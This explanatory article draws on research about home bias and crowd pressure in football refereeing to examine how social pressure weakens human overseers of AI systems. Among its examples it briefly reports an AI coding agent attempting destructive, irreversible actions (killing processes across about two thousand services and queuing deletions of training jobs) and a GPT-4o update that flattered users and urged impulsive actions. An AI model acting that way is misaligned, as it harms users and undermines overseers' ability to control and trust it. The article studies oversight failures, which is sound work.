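# Social pressure on people who judge AI outputs in real time, and what sports refereeing shows about it

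## What do referees and AI overseers have in common?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system produces or does, and correct or stop it when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the work into monitoring and intervening. They call oversight real-time when a person can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An overseer, in the broad sense, is anyone whose job is to check, approve or stop what an AI system does.

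Referees and umpires do a similar job to AI overseers. They watch play, decide quickly whether someone broke a rule, and either stop the game or let it go on. They do this in front of a crowd and under time pressure, sometimes when a rich and famous club has a stake in the decision. Economists and psychologists have studied for decades how these conditions affect their calls. Many AI overseers now work under rather similar conditions.

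### Who oversees AI, and what their mistakes cost

An overseer can err by letting a faulty output or action through (a wrong pass) or by stopping or marking down one that was fine (a wrong intervention). How much harm each error does depends on the job.

Raters score or compare AI answers, often to produce training data. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors whom OpenAI hires to read real ChatGPT prompts. For each prompt, the contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques candidate replies. A rater makes a wrong pass by giving a bad reply a high score. This hurts nobody at that moment, but training pushes a model towards replies that score well, so the model can repeat the mistake in many later conversations. A low score for a good reply teaches the model to avoid something useful.

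Other overseers approve the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands on a computer. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, long asked its users to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example of the damage a wrong approval could do. In one session inside the company, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software, and had queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. An automated check caught these actions. A wrong intervention usually interrupts the agent and makes it take a slower route to the same result.

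Operators watch a system while it runs, or respond when it requests help. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reported that no crash followed. The agent's mistake let the car proceed and could have killed a child, whereas a mistaken intervention would have kept the car waiting in traffic.

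In April 2025, before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, some of its expert testers said that the update "felt" slightly off. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. If the update had been sound, holding it back would have delayed something that the trial users liked.

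*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts from earlier work four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. OpenAI's testers had at least some of the knowledge but, unlike referees, did not make the decision themselves.

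### Discretionary calls

Social pressure can most easily influence discretionary calls, which the rules leave partly to the official's judgement. In football, whether a defender's push was enough for a penalty is discretionary, while whether the ball crossed the goal line is a matter of fact. The question from the car in Austin was also factual, but much of what raters and testers decide is discretionary. One of the guides that Cox saw calls for replies in an "appropriately warm" style, and two careful raters could easily disagree about what that means. OpenAI likewise writes that its hands-on testing involves "judgment and taste".

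A numerical standard does not always remove discretion. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that picks candidates for job interviews, whose provider has specified minimum selection rates for minority groups. The system selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is evidence of unfairness by the provider's own standard. Whether it amounts to unfairness will often be up to the overseer or the overseer's supervisor. If ten men and ten women applied, the gap is one invitation. An overseer could therefore give a respectable reason for whichever decision they wanted to make, whether that was to let the list through or to stop it.

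### Where the pressure comes from

Audience pressure is the influence on a judgement of people who watch it or will learn of it. For a referee, these people are the crowd and, later, the television viewers. For an AI overseer, they may be colleagues in the room or a manager who reads the log afterwards.

Deadline pressure comes from limited time, a quota or a launch date. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026), a former government employee who took on AI training work, described tasks with timers that passed the work to someone else if he ran over. This is one man's account on a personal blog, so it illustrates the pressure but doesn't show how common it is. Even in a friendly workshop, Faas and colleagues gave participants only 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward overseers for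 accepting AI outputs quickly.

Status pressure comes from a party with more power, prestige or seniority than the judge. A famous club exerts it on a referee. An employer who wants to launch can exert it on a tester, and a supervisor who has already formed a view can exert it on the person checking the interview list. Status pressure overlaps with pressure from deadlines and crowds. A launch date announced by an employer is a deadline backed by a powerful party, and a famous club usually brings a large crowd, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which pressure influenced the judge.

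### Two reasons for going along

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons why people go along with others. Under normative influence, people conform to what others expect to gain approval or avoid disapproval. Under informational influence, they treat others' views as evidence about what is true. A referee who hears a stadium roar for a penalty might make the same call for either reason, because he dreads the booing or because thousands of people seem to have seen a foul.

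The second reason could apply to the Austin incident. Four other vehicles passed the school bus before the remote agent answered. If the agent could see them, the agent might have taken their driving as evidence that the bus's signals were off. This is speculation, as the NTSB's preliminary account gives no cause for the agent's answer.

Deutsch and Gerard tested their distinction on 101 college students, who judged which of three lines matched a given line in length. Each student made 36 judgements. On 24 of them, the other participants, whose answers the experimenters controlled, unanimously gave a wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the others gave the same wrong answer 7.1 times on average, compared with 5.9 times for students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. This difference is consistent with privacy weakening normative influence. The remaining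 errors are harder to interpret. Some presumably reflect informational influence, but the experimenters found that many students had not realised their answers were anonymous.

Two variations had much larger effects. In one, students behind partitions learned that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Following a wrong majority could only hurt the group's chances, yet these students made 12.5 such errors, about twice as many as before. Seven of the fifteen said without being asked that they felt obligated to the others. In the other variation, students wrote down their own answers on paper before learning what the others had said, and the errors fell to between 1.4 and 2.5. The groups had only 11 to 15 students each, and judging lines is very different from judging software. Still, the experiment shows that social pressure can affect people who are alone and out of sight if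 they feel part of a group.

Deutsch and Gerard also proposed that people who are less sure of their own judgement are more open to both kinds of influence. Their results fit this, as students in the face-to-face condition averaged 4.1 errors when the experimenters removed the lines before anyone answered, compared with 3.0 when the lines stayed in view.

### A threshold model

A simple algebraic model can make the role of uncertainty precise. In *Inequity Aversion in Subjective Evaluations*, Morabito and Scoppa (2024) model a referee who must decide whether to award a penalty. The referee dislikes making mistakes and treating the two teams unequally. If we replace the second dislike with a dislike of the social consequences of a decision, the same model describes an overseer under pressure.

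Let p be the overseer's estimate of the probability that the output or action is faulty. Let φ (phi) be the overseer's penalty for a mistake, and suppose for now that it is the same for a wrong pass and a wrong intervention. Let s be an extra social penalty for intervening, whether or not the intervention is right, such as annoyed colleagues or a displeased client.

- If the overseer intervenes, the decision is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the social cost comes on top. The expected cost is (1 − p)φ + s.
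- If the overseer lets it pass, the decision is wrong with probability p. The expected cost is pφ.

Intervening is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)φ + s < pφ. Adding pφ to both sides gives φ + s < 2pφ, and dividing by 2φ gives the rule:

p > (φ + s) / 2φ

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which is how sure the overseer must be that something is wrong before acting. The table shows the threshold at several levels of social cost, and whether the overseer would act in a doubtful case and a clear one.

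| Social cost s | Threshold | Doubtful case (p = 0.60) | Clear case (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | intervenes | intervenes |
| 0.25φ | 0.625 | passes | intervenes |
| 0.5φ | 0.75 | passes | intervenes |
| 0.8φ | 0.90 | passes | intervenes |
| φ or more | 1 or more | passes | passes |

Without social pressure (s = 0), the overseer intervenes whenever a fault is more likely than not. At s = 0.5φ, the overseer still stops near-certain faults and passes anything that looks sound, but now also passes cases with p between 0.5 and 0.75. Once s reaches φ, the threshold reaches 1, so the overseer never intervenes.

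An experiment that tests overseers only on obvious faults may therefore miss a real effect of moderate pressure. The bias is also hard to see in any single decision, because each flipped call was doubtful and the overseer can defend it. It appears only when someone looks at many such calls together and finds that they lean the same way.

Pressure can also push towards intervention, as when a home crowd demands a penalty. Then s is negative and the threshold drops. At s = −0.5φ it is 0.25, so the referee penalises some contact that he thinks was probably fair. The threshold also shifts in Morabito and Scoppa's original model. After one team has received a penalty, the referee needs less evidence to award one to the other team, and more to award a second to the same team.

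The assumption that both errors are equally bad is unrealistic for a school bus or a production database. If a wrong pass is nine times as bad for the overseer as a wrong intervention, the same calculation puts the threshold at 0.1 without pressure. Social pressure half as bad as a wrong intervention then raises it only to 0.15. High stakes should therefore protect against pressure, but only if the overseer feels them, because the model includes only consequences for the person deciding. A contractor who will never learn what a bad rating led to may be influenced more by the timer than by the risk of a mistake.

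### Threshold and sensitivity

An overseer may also fail to notice faults, even when the threshold hasn't changed. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate these two problems. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, or how well a person can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from response bias, or how ready the person is to report an error given the evidence they perceive. A raised threshold is a form of response bias.

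Counting false alarms (sound actions stopped) as well as missed faults shows whether pressure has raised an overseer's threshold for stopping an action or made the overseer worse at seeing faults. Suppose an overseer sees 100 faulty actions and 100 sound ones, and normally stops 80 of the faulty ones and 20 of the sound ones. Under pressure, the overseer stops only 60 of the faulty ones, and so misses 40 in both cases. If the threshold has risen and sensitivity is unchanged, the number of false alarms will also fall, to about 8. If the overseer has become worse at seeing faults, it may instead rise, say to 40.

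Pressure can keep an overseer from noticing a fault or make them reluctant to report it, and the two problems need different remedies. Hiding the overseer's identity from an angry client may reduce the reluctance, but it doesn't help someone who has 15 seconds to read a page. More time or better information helps that person, but may do little for an overseer who sees the fault and is afraid to report it. Some pressures, such as a strict timer, could plausibly cause both problems. Gaube and colleagues list too little viewing time among the things that stop overseers from noticing a warning sign, and the perceived downsides of errors and interventions among those that shape how they interpret it.

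Anthropic's research on its approval prompts doesn't settle why people catch fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on. The company paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, attributes careless approval to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. That would be a loss of sensitivity, but the rate would also fall if testers had come to see refusing as a nuisance. Distinguishing between these explanations also requires knowing how often testers refused harmless commands.

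### Why sport is useful

Morabito and Scoppa point out that in most workplaces researchers cannot observe the merit of a decision, the information behind it or the pressure on the person who made it. Researchers can observe all three better in sport, though not perfectly. Morabito and Scoppa's data cover about 21,400 matches in five European football leagues over twelve seasons, with about 2.1 million minute-by-minute observations drawn from published match commentary. The data include the score at each moment, the size of the crowd and the name of the referee. The large sample matters because a shift in a referee's threshold shows up only across many doubtful calls, such as how many minutes to add for stoppages when the home team is losing.

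Conditions in sport also sometimes change abruptly. When the COVID-19 pandemic emptied the stadiums, teams kept playing in the same leagues under largely the same rules. This was a natural experiment, a change that nobody made for research but that helps to separate cause from coincidence. Researchers can also compare calls before and after leagues adopted video review. Refereeing differs from rating AI outputs, so the comparison has limits, but there is no evidence on this scale for AI oversight. When US Senator Markey's office asked self-driving car companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often remote operators step in to help their vehicles, every company refused to disclose it.

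## How far do referees bend calls towards the home team?

Home bias is officials' tendency to favour the team playing at its own ground. Totals of penalties and cards are a poor measure of it. In Morabito and Scoppa's data, home teams received about 40% more penalties than visitors and about 12% fewer yellow cards. But home teams also took about 24% more shots, and a team that attacks more will win more penalties even from a neutral referee. The gap in penalties is larger than the gap in shots, which suggests bias, but nobody knows how many penalties a given number of shots should produce. Many researchers have therefore studied decisions about added time, which depend less on how the teams play.

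### Why added time is a good test

In football the clock keeps running when play stops, and the referee adds minutes at the end of each half to make up for the lost time. Butler and Butler (2017), in *Fergie Time and the Allocation of Additional Time*, trace the practice to an English match in 1891. Aston Villa led Stoke 1–0 with two minutes left when Stoke won a penalty. Villa's goalkeeper kicked the only ball out of the ground, and the match ended before anyone could get it back.

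*Law 7 The Duration of the Match* (2026), published by England's Football Association, requires the referee to allow for all playing time lost in a half, including time lost to substitutions, injuries, disciplinary sanctions and time-wasting. Another official holds up a board showing the minimum number of added minutes, which the referee may increase but not reduce. In practice, researchers writing for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ explain, referees estimate the lost time, often by rule of thumb, while players, managers and spectators put pressure on them.

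Added time is easy to measure, and match records show most of the events that should determine it. Extra minutes clearly help a team that is a goal behind. A neutral referee would add the same amount for the same stoppages whether the home team was a goal behind or a goal ahead, so a difference between those two cases may be home bias.

The test's one weak spot is time-wasting. A team that is ahead has a reason to dawdle over throw-ins and goal kicks. The referee should add time for this, but match records rarely show how much time was wasted. If visiting teams waste more time when ahead than home teams do, even a neutral referee will add more time when the home team is behind.

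### Spanish referees in the 1990s

*Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) applied this test to professional referees in Spain and found a large bias. According to *Are You Blind, Ref?*, an account from Chicago Booth, Prendergast's business school, referees added an average of 3.95 minutes in close matches when the home team was behind and 2.08 minutes when it was ahead. The average over all situations was 2.93 minutes. A home team that needed a goal therefore got almost two minutes more to score it than a visiting team in the same position.

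When one team was far ahead, the referees added roughly the average amount of time and showed no home bias. This rules out some innocent explanations, such as visiting players needing longer treatment for injuries, because the extra time should then not have depended on the score in this way. Time-wasting remains a possible explanation, because it also happens mostly in close matches.

The researchers also used a change in incentives. In the mid-1990s a win became worth three points instead of two, while a draw stayed at one. A home team that led by a goal and then conceded an equaliser now lost two points instead of one, while a home team that was behind still gained one by equalising. If referees respond to what the home crowd has at stake, the change should have made them keener to end matches that the home team was winning. The gap between the two situations did grow, from 1 minute 30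 seconds in the 1994–95 season to almost 2 minutes by 1998–99. This fits the theory, but other things may have changed over those four years.

Garicano and colleagues conclude that the referees wanted to satisfy the crowd. *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (2024) revisits the study and stresses that a person under pressure may care about several groups at once, so the crowd may not have been the only group the referees had in mind.

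### The same tackles, with and without noise

In match data, home and away teams differ in many ways besides the crowd, but an experiment can vary the crowd noise alone. Nevill, Balmer and Williams (2002), in *The influence of crowd noise and experience upon refereeing decisions in football*, recruited 40 qualified referees from a club in North Staffordshire, England. The referees watched 47 challenges from a Premier League match between Liverpool, the home team, and Leicester City. The researchers randomly assigned 22 referees to hear the crowd and 18 to watch in silence.

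The tape paused for six seconds after each challenge, just before the real referee's decision became visible. During the pause, the participants wrote down one of four answers: foul by a home player, foul by an away player, no foul, or uncertain. The average referee in each group answered as follows.

| Answer | With crowd noise | In silence |
|---|---|---|
| Foul by home player | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| Foul by away player | 9.9 | 9.3 |
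| No foul | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| Uncertain | 7.4 | 3.7 |

Referees who heard the crowd called 15.5% fewer fouls against the home team, Liverpool, than those who didn't. They also called slightly more fouls against the visitors, Leicester, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The last row helps to explain how this happened. The noise doubled the number of times referees were unsure about Liverpool's tackles. It did not convince them that the tackles were fair, as they also chose "no foul" slightly less often. In a real match a referee who is unsure lets play go on, so doubt about a home player's tackle favours the home team. In terms of the threshold model, the noise seems to have lowered referees' confidence that a home player had committed a foul, or raised the confidence they needed to call one. If it had only distracted them, they should have called fewer fouls against the visitors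 as well.

Referees may also treat crowd noise as evidence of a foul. In *Crowd noise as a cue in referee decisions* (2010), Unkelbach and Memmert propose that noise tends to accompany fouls, so referees learn to use it. But a partisan crowd shouts mainly about one team's fouls. This would be informational influence, and it fits the experiment fairly well, since a crowd on videotape cannot boo the person watching. Nevill and colleagues suggest instead that referees avoid the stress of an unpopular call by making no call. That could still happen in a quiet room if it had become a habit.

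The experiment is often cited, but it deserves some caution. It used a single match, so the result may partly depend on those two teams or those 47 tackles. The difference in home fouls is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4.9% of the time. The true probability may be higher, because the analysis appears to treat every decision as independent, although a strict referee tends to be strict throughout. The evidence for the increase in uncertainty is much stronger.

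The referees ranged from newly qualified to 43 years of experience. The most experienced were more often uncertain, but Nevill and colleagues found no sign that noise affected them less. The calls were also hard enough that the referees disagreed on all 47 challenges, as one would expect of discretionary calls, and this left plenty of room for noise to influence the verdicts.

### Fairness to whichever team is behind

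Morabito and Scoppa offer an alternative explanation for part of the pattern in added time. In the 13,810 matches in their data in which the teams were level or one goal apart after 90 minutes, referees added the least time when the scores were level. If referees only wanted to please the home crowd, they would have added the least when the home team was ahead.

Referees allowed 0.38 minutes more stoppage time when the home team was a goal behind than when the score was level, and 0.16 minutes more when the visitors were a goal behind. These estimates account for substitutions, injuries, cards, video reviews, team strength and the habits of individual referees, among other things. The results were nearly identical when the researchers used the stoppage time the referee announced, which they had for 10,673 matches, instead of the time actually played.

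Morabito and Scoppa infer that referees want to give any losing team a chance to catch up, or at least want to be seen as fair. They think this desire operates alongside crowd pressure. Time-wasting is another possible explanation. A leading team, home or away, has reason to slow the game down, and a referee who adds time for that is only following the rules. The controls do not include slow throw-ins or goal kicks, so some of the extra time for both teams may be correct.

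The difference between the two figures, 0.22 minutes or about 13 seconds, is the home bias that remains. The corresponding gap in the Spanish study was 1.87 minutes, or 112 seconds, more than eight times as large. The two studies cover different leagues and decades, and the Spanish averages may leave more of the stoppages unaccounted for, so the drop isn't a reliable measure of progress. But two minutes is probably far too high an estimate of home bias in modern football.

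Penalties provide stronger evidence that referees want to be even-handed. Morabito and Scoppa cite a report in the newspaper *Corriere dello Sport* that a manager at the Italian club Bologna asked a referee why he had denied Bologna a penalty against Juventus in August 2023. The referee reportedly replied that he had earlier denied one to Juventus.

The match data show the same pattern. After a home team received a penalty, its chance of another fell by 6.4 percentage points, and a penalty for the visitors raised the home team's chance by 3.8 points. For visiting teams, the fall was 4.9 points and the rise was 2.2. Morabito and Scoppa scale these changes to a whole match, in which a home team averages 0.18 penalties. Red and yellow cards followed the same pattern. For example, a red card for the home team made another for that team less likely and one for the visitors more likely.

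Players might cause some of this. Defenders who have just conceded a penalty may tackle more carefully, which would make a second penalty for the same opponents less likely. But that does not easily explain why the defenders' own team becomes more likely to win one, since the analysis takes account of the score, shots and fouls. Morabito and Scoppa describe an experiment by Plessner and Betsch (2001) in which players could not react to earlier calls. Referees and players judged 20 filmed scenes, and the experimenters varied the order of the ambiguous ones. Participants who had already given a team a penalty were less likely to give it another and more likely to give one to its opponents.

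This offsetting works in both directions, so it does not cancel home bias, but it does mean that a referee's calls depend on earlier ones. The same may be true of other people who make a long series of decisions. Morabito and Scoppa cite Chen and colleagues (2016), who found that asylum judges were more likely to refuse an applicant after granting asylum to the previous one. An overseer who has just stopped three of an AI agent's actions might feel that they should let the next one through, though these studies did not test that.

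### Empty stadiums and video review

If fairness and crowd pressure both affect referees, removing the crowd should reduce the home team's advantage in added time, but referees should still favour whichever team is losing. Morabito and Scoppa's results somewhat support this. With a crowd, referees added 0.37 minutes when the home team was behind and 0.15 when the visitors were. In closed-door matches during the pandemic, they added 0.49 and 0.35. The gap shrank from about 13 seconds to about 8. But closed-door matches make up only about a tenth of the data, so the 5-second change could easily be due to chance.

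The offsetting of penalties did not depend on spectators either. When the home team had received one more penalty than the visitors, its chance of receiving another was 5.5 percentage points lower with a crowd and 8.3 points lower without one. The second estimate is too imprecise to show that offsetting grew in empty stadiums, but it does show that offsetting continued there.

Morabito and Scoppa also compared matches with and without a video assistant referee (VAR), an official who reviews certain decisions on replay. The home advantage in added time was almost the same with VAR as without it, which is not surprising, since the VAR does not review how many minutes the referee adds. Offsetting was slightly weaker with VAR for penalties (5.5 points, compared with 6.1 without) and more clearly so for red cards (4.4, compared with 7.1). Both differences are small relative to their uncertainty,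 and leagues that adopted VAR may have changed in other ways at the same time.

### No detectable home bias in the Premier League

Butler and Butler found no home bias in 1,515 English Premier League matches from August 2009 to May 2013. Before any adjustment, referees added an average of 263 seconds when the home team was winning and 267 when it was losing. After adjusting for goals, cards, substitutions and serious injuries, Butler and Butler found that referees added more time when either team was ahead than when the scores were level. Morabito and Scoppa later reported the same pattern across five leagues.

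In the 985 matches that were level or one goal apart, neither a home lead nor a home deficit had a statistically significant effect on added time. Butler and Butler say their results support the view that professional referees, whom the league already employed, are less prone to favour the home team. Their title refers to "Fergie time", the popular belief that Manchester United under Alex Ferguson received extra minutes when they needed them. They also found no sign that referees favoured the league's six biggest clubs in close matches, although some of those comparisons rest on fewer than 200 matches.

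Butler and Butler's null result could mean that there is no bias or that their study was too small to detect it. In their close matches, the estimates imply that referees added about 9 seconds more when the home team was behind than when it was ahead, which is not far from Morabito and Scoppa's 13 seconds. Added time varied a lot from match to match, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds across the full sample, so these data can rule out a bias of nearly two minutes but cannot distinguish one of 13 seconds from none.

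| Study | Matches | Extra time when the home team trails by one, compared with when it leads by one |
|---|---|---|
| Garicano and colleagues | Spain, 1990s | 112 seconds |
| Morabito and Scoppa | Five leagues, 2012–2024 | 13 seconds |
| Butler and Butler | Premier League, 2009–2013 | 9 seconds, not distinguishable from zero |

The two more recent studies therefore agree more closely than their headlines suggest. Both are compatible with a home bias of around ten seconds, and in both, referees responded at least as much to one team losing as to which team was at home.

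### Added time on neutral ground

Referees may also respond to the importance of the moment, whoever is playing. In *Objective Calls Under the Spotlight*, Butler, Butler and Singleton (2025) studied the 2022 World Cup and the 2024 European Championship, where most teams play on neutral ground. They used television broadcasts to time both halves of all 115 matches to the second. The same referee applies the same rule at the end of each half, about an hour apart, but the second decision can end the match.

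Referees added 181 seconds to first halves on average and 380 to second halves. Much of the difference is legitimate, because second halves contain more substitutions, goals and cards. After accounting for such events, Butler and colleagues still found about 86 unexplained seconds in second halves, or 121 in their fullest model. The evidence is firmer for the World Cup than for the European Championship, where one of the main estimates could be due to chance.

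They attribute the extra time to social pressure and high stakes, and suggest that referees might also enjoy being the centre of attention for longer. The data do not measure these motives directly. The unexplained gap was no larger in knockout matches than in group matches, which counts against the stakes explanation. Unrecorded time-wasting is again a possible cause, since teams protecting a result have more reason to waste time late in the match.

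At the World Cup, each additional goal between the teams reduced second-half added time by about 7 seconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. This effect was about 56 seconds lower than the effect in first halves, but most of that difference arose because referees added less time in first halves when the score was close. The University of Stirling's press summary of the research, *Football referees add unexplained additional time*, overstates the second-half effect by reporting that an extra goal at 90 minutes cut added time by around a minute. Close scores had no clear effect at the European Championship.

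### How often the bias changes a result

Added time affects the result only if someone scores in it. Butler and Butler report that the result (win, draw or defeat) changed during second-half added time in nearly 7% of their Premier League matches. That added time averaged 265 seconds. Almost all of those changes must have come in the 65% of matches that were close, so the result changed in roughly 11% of close matches.

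If goals come at a steady rate, another 13 seconds would change the result of roughly 0.5% of close matches. In a Premier League season of 380 matches, about 140 have one team leading by a single goal after 90 minutes. A bias of 13 seconds would therefore change fewer than one result a season, while the Spanish gap of 112 seconds would change about six. Both estimates are probably too high, because either team can change the result of a level match by scoring, but only the losing team can do so when the lead is one goal.

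Nevill and colleagues cite figures from 40,493 football matches, in which home teams won 68.3% of those that were not drawn. Bias in added time can explain only a very small part of that advantage. Biased fouls, penalties and red cards could explain more, since a single penalty can decide a match, but the noise experiment does not show how many of the uncalled fouls would have led to a goal. Nevill and colleagues note that the 15.5% drop in fouls called against the home team is close to the home advantage in wins, but the two percentages measure different things, so their similarity is not evidence that one causes the other.

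Chicago Booth points out that home bias need not distort a league table much, because each team plays about half its matches at home and the errors roughly cancel. AI oversight has no such balance, because if every developer wants its own model approved, pressure on testers pushes all their decisions in the same direction. Even in football, the errors cancel only if every club's supporters put the same pressure on referees, and Garicano and colleagues found that the bias varied with the size and make-up of the crowd.

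## Is the crowd the cause, or the powerful club?

Garicano and colleagues attributed referees' home bias in Spain to the crowd, partly because the bias was larger in matches with bigger attendances. But football's biggest crowds mostly belong to its richest and most successful clubs, so a referee who adds an extra minute for Real Madrid may be influenced by the full stadium or by the club's power.

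Comparing fuller and emptier stadiums does not separate the crowd's influence from the club's, because attendance depends largely on who is playing. In *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure*, the economists Békés, Borza and Fleck found that the home team, the league, the season and the visitors' popularity together explain about three quarters of the variation in how full stadiums are. Comparing stadiums by design has the same drawback. Earlier researchers found less home bias where a running track separates the fans from the pitch, which suggests that distance weakens the crowd's influence. But none of Germany's top clubs has a track, so a track there is also a sign of a less successful club.

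A closed-door match removes the crowd but leaves the club, its players, its staff and its stadium. Home bias should therefore vanish in these matches if the crowd causes it, but remain if the club's power does.

### Yellow cards without a crowd

After football violence in early 2007, the Italian government required stadiums to meet new security rules. Harvard's *Social pressure and biased refereeing in Italian soccer* explains that clubs whose stadiums fell short had to play without spectators. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks (2010), in *Behavior under social pressure*, used 21 of these matches and concluded that crowds had made referees favour the home team. Their 2007 working paper of the same title reports that when spectators were present, referees punished visiting players much more harshly and home players much more lightly.

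*Eliminating supportive crowds reduces referee bias* (Reade, Schreyer and Singleton, 2022) describes the Italian results a little differently, with both teams receiving fewer yellow cards (formal cautions) in the empty stadiums and the gap between the teams narrowing. On either account, the crowd seems to have hurt the visitors, but 21 matches are too few to show how it affected the home team.

Reade and colleagues therefore looked for more closed-door matches, and found 160 in seven Italian, French and European competitions between 2002 and March 2020. These were typically one-off punishments for corruption, racist abuse or violence. They stopped at the pandemic because it changed more than attendance. Leagues allowed more substitutions and scheduled matches closer together, and players may have avoided close contact.

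Punishment matches are not a random sample, because a club with violent fans may also have unusually bitter rivalries. To allow for this, Reade and colleagues compared 97 of the closed-door matches with 183 ordinary ones between the same two teams in the same stadium, at most two calendar years apart. They also adjusted for the teams' form and each referee's habits. Visiting teams received about 20% fewer yellow cards in empty stadiums. Neither the home teams' cards nor the number of fouls clearly changed.

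Some of the other results are less certain. The gap in cards per foul also narrowed in 35 closed-door matches, but that narrowing disappears in a broader comparison that includes 65.

The pandemic provided far more matches to study. In *No Fans–No Pressure*, Leitner and Richlan (2021) compared 641 matches played with few or no spectators, from the final rounds of the 2019–20 season in eight European leagues, with 645 matches from the same rounds a year earlier, when the stadiums were open. Yellow cards for fouls rose by 26% for home teams and by only 3% for visitors, and the increase for home teams appeared whether they were winning, drawing or losing. Leitner and Richlan infer that crowds normally lead referees to spare the home team rather than punish the visitors.

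This finding agrees closely with Reade and colleagues on the gap between the teams, though it seems to contradict their finding that the visitors' cards changed and the home team's did not. The table covers yellow cards for all offences, and the last column shows how far the balance of cards moved in the visitors' favour. For Leitner and Richlan, that figure is calculated from their card totals.

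| Study | Closed-door matches | Home team's cards | Visitors' cards | Shift in the gap, per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reade and colleagues | 97 | −5% (could be chance) | −20% | 0.35 cards |
| Leitner and Richlan | 641 | +12% (borderline) | −5.5% (could be chance) | 0.35 cards |

Reade and colleagues add that Bryson and colleagues (2021) also estimated a shift of about a third of a card, from almost 1,500 closed-door matches in 17 countries. That sample covers the same months as Leitner and Richlan's, so the two are not independent. The estimate from before the pandemic is also imprecise, and it falls to 0.23 cards, which could be chance, when Reade and colleagues adjust for each pairing of teams. Despite these limits, the agreement between the estimates is encouraging.

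The gap between the two teams' cards is more trustworthy than either team's total. If referees became stricter after the lockdown, both teams' cards would rise and the gap would stay the same. For example, if empty stadiums cut the visitors' cards by 0.35 per match and did not affect the home team's, a general rise of about a quarter of a card per team would produce almost exactly what Leitner and Richlan saw. Their data do show changes that affected both teams. Cards for unsporting behaviour fell by more than half for both, while cards for criticising the referee rose by 53% for home teams and 37% for visitors.

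### When the players change too

Even the gap might narrow without any change in refereeing. Home players may attack less without a crowd behind them, which gives the visitors fewer reasons to foul. Home players may also tackle more recklessly, as Leitner and Richlan acknowledge. Crowds can affect players. Békés and colleagues cite Caselli and colleagues (2022), who found that African players performed better in closed-door matches.

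Counting fouls helps only partly. In Leitner and Richlan's matches, home teams' fouls rose by 3.7%, far less than their cards for fouls, so the number of fouls cannot explain the increase in cards. But the fouls may have been more serious. The statistics also include only the fouls that referees call, and Nevill and colleagues' experiment suggests that crowd noise affects those calls. Adjusting for fouls may therefore remove part of the bias that a researcher is trying to measure.

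The first closed-door matches of the pandemic may also have been unusual. Schank, Voigt and Orthey (2024), in *During and after COVID-19*, studied eight seasons of Germany's top division. In the last nine rounds of 2019–20, the first without spectators, the home team's chance of winning fell by 13 percentage points, and away teams won more often than home teams. The following season, home advantage returned to near its old level, although most stadiums were still empty.

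Schank and colleagues think teams got used to the silence, but mention that the early drop may have been a general effect of lockdown. Their data cover match results rather than refereeing, but all of Leitner and Richlan's empty-stadium matches come from those first months, so the change in cards may have been temporary too.

### Added time without a crowd

To study added time, Békés and colleagues collected data on 18,118 matches played between 2011 and 2021 in the top leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, about 2,100 of them without spectators. They analysed 6,667 matches in which one goal separated the teams after 90 minutes, leaving out those with exceptionally long interruptions.

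Their records give the time of every pass, foul and throw-in, or about one event every 3.6 seconds. They could therefore estimate how long the ball was out of play, including during slow throw-ins, which Morabito and Scoppa could not do. They also adjusted for how far forward the losing team was playing during added time, because a referee may let an attack finish before ending the match.

Referees added 13 seconds more when the home team was a goal behind than when it was a goal ahead, the same figure Morabito and Scoppa found. Békés and colleagues also applied the Spanish researchers' older model to their own data and got 9 seconds, so the newer method doesn't explain why modern estimates are so much smaller than the Spanish estimate of nearly two minutes.

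Békés and colleagues found that the bias was just one second smaller in empty stadiums, but the margin of error on that change runs from a fall of 11 seconds to a rise of 9. Morabito and Scoppa's estimate for many of the same matches, a fall from 13 seconds to 8, is well within that range. The bias probably does not come entirely from the crowd, because it would then have disappeared in empty stadiums, but the crowd could still cause most of it. Békés and colleagues' conclusion that the crowd does not cause the bias is therefore too strong.

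In pre-pandemic data from Reade and colleagues, referees added about 11 seconds more when the home team trailed by one goal than when it led by one, both with fans and without. This matches the result of Békés and colleagues, but only 77 closed-door matches had information on added time, and fewer of those ended with a one-goal margin.

### More time for successful clubs

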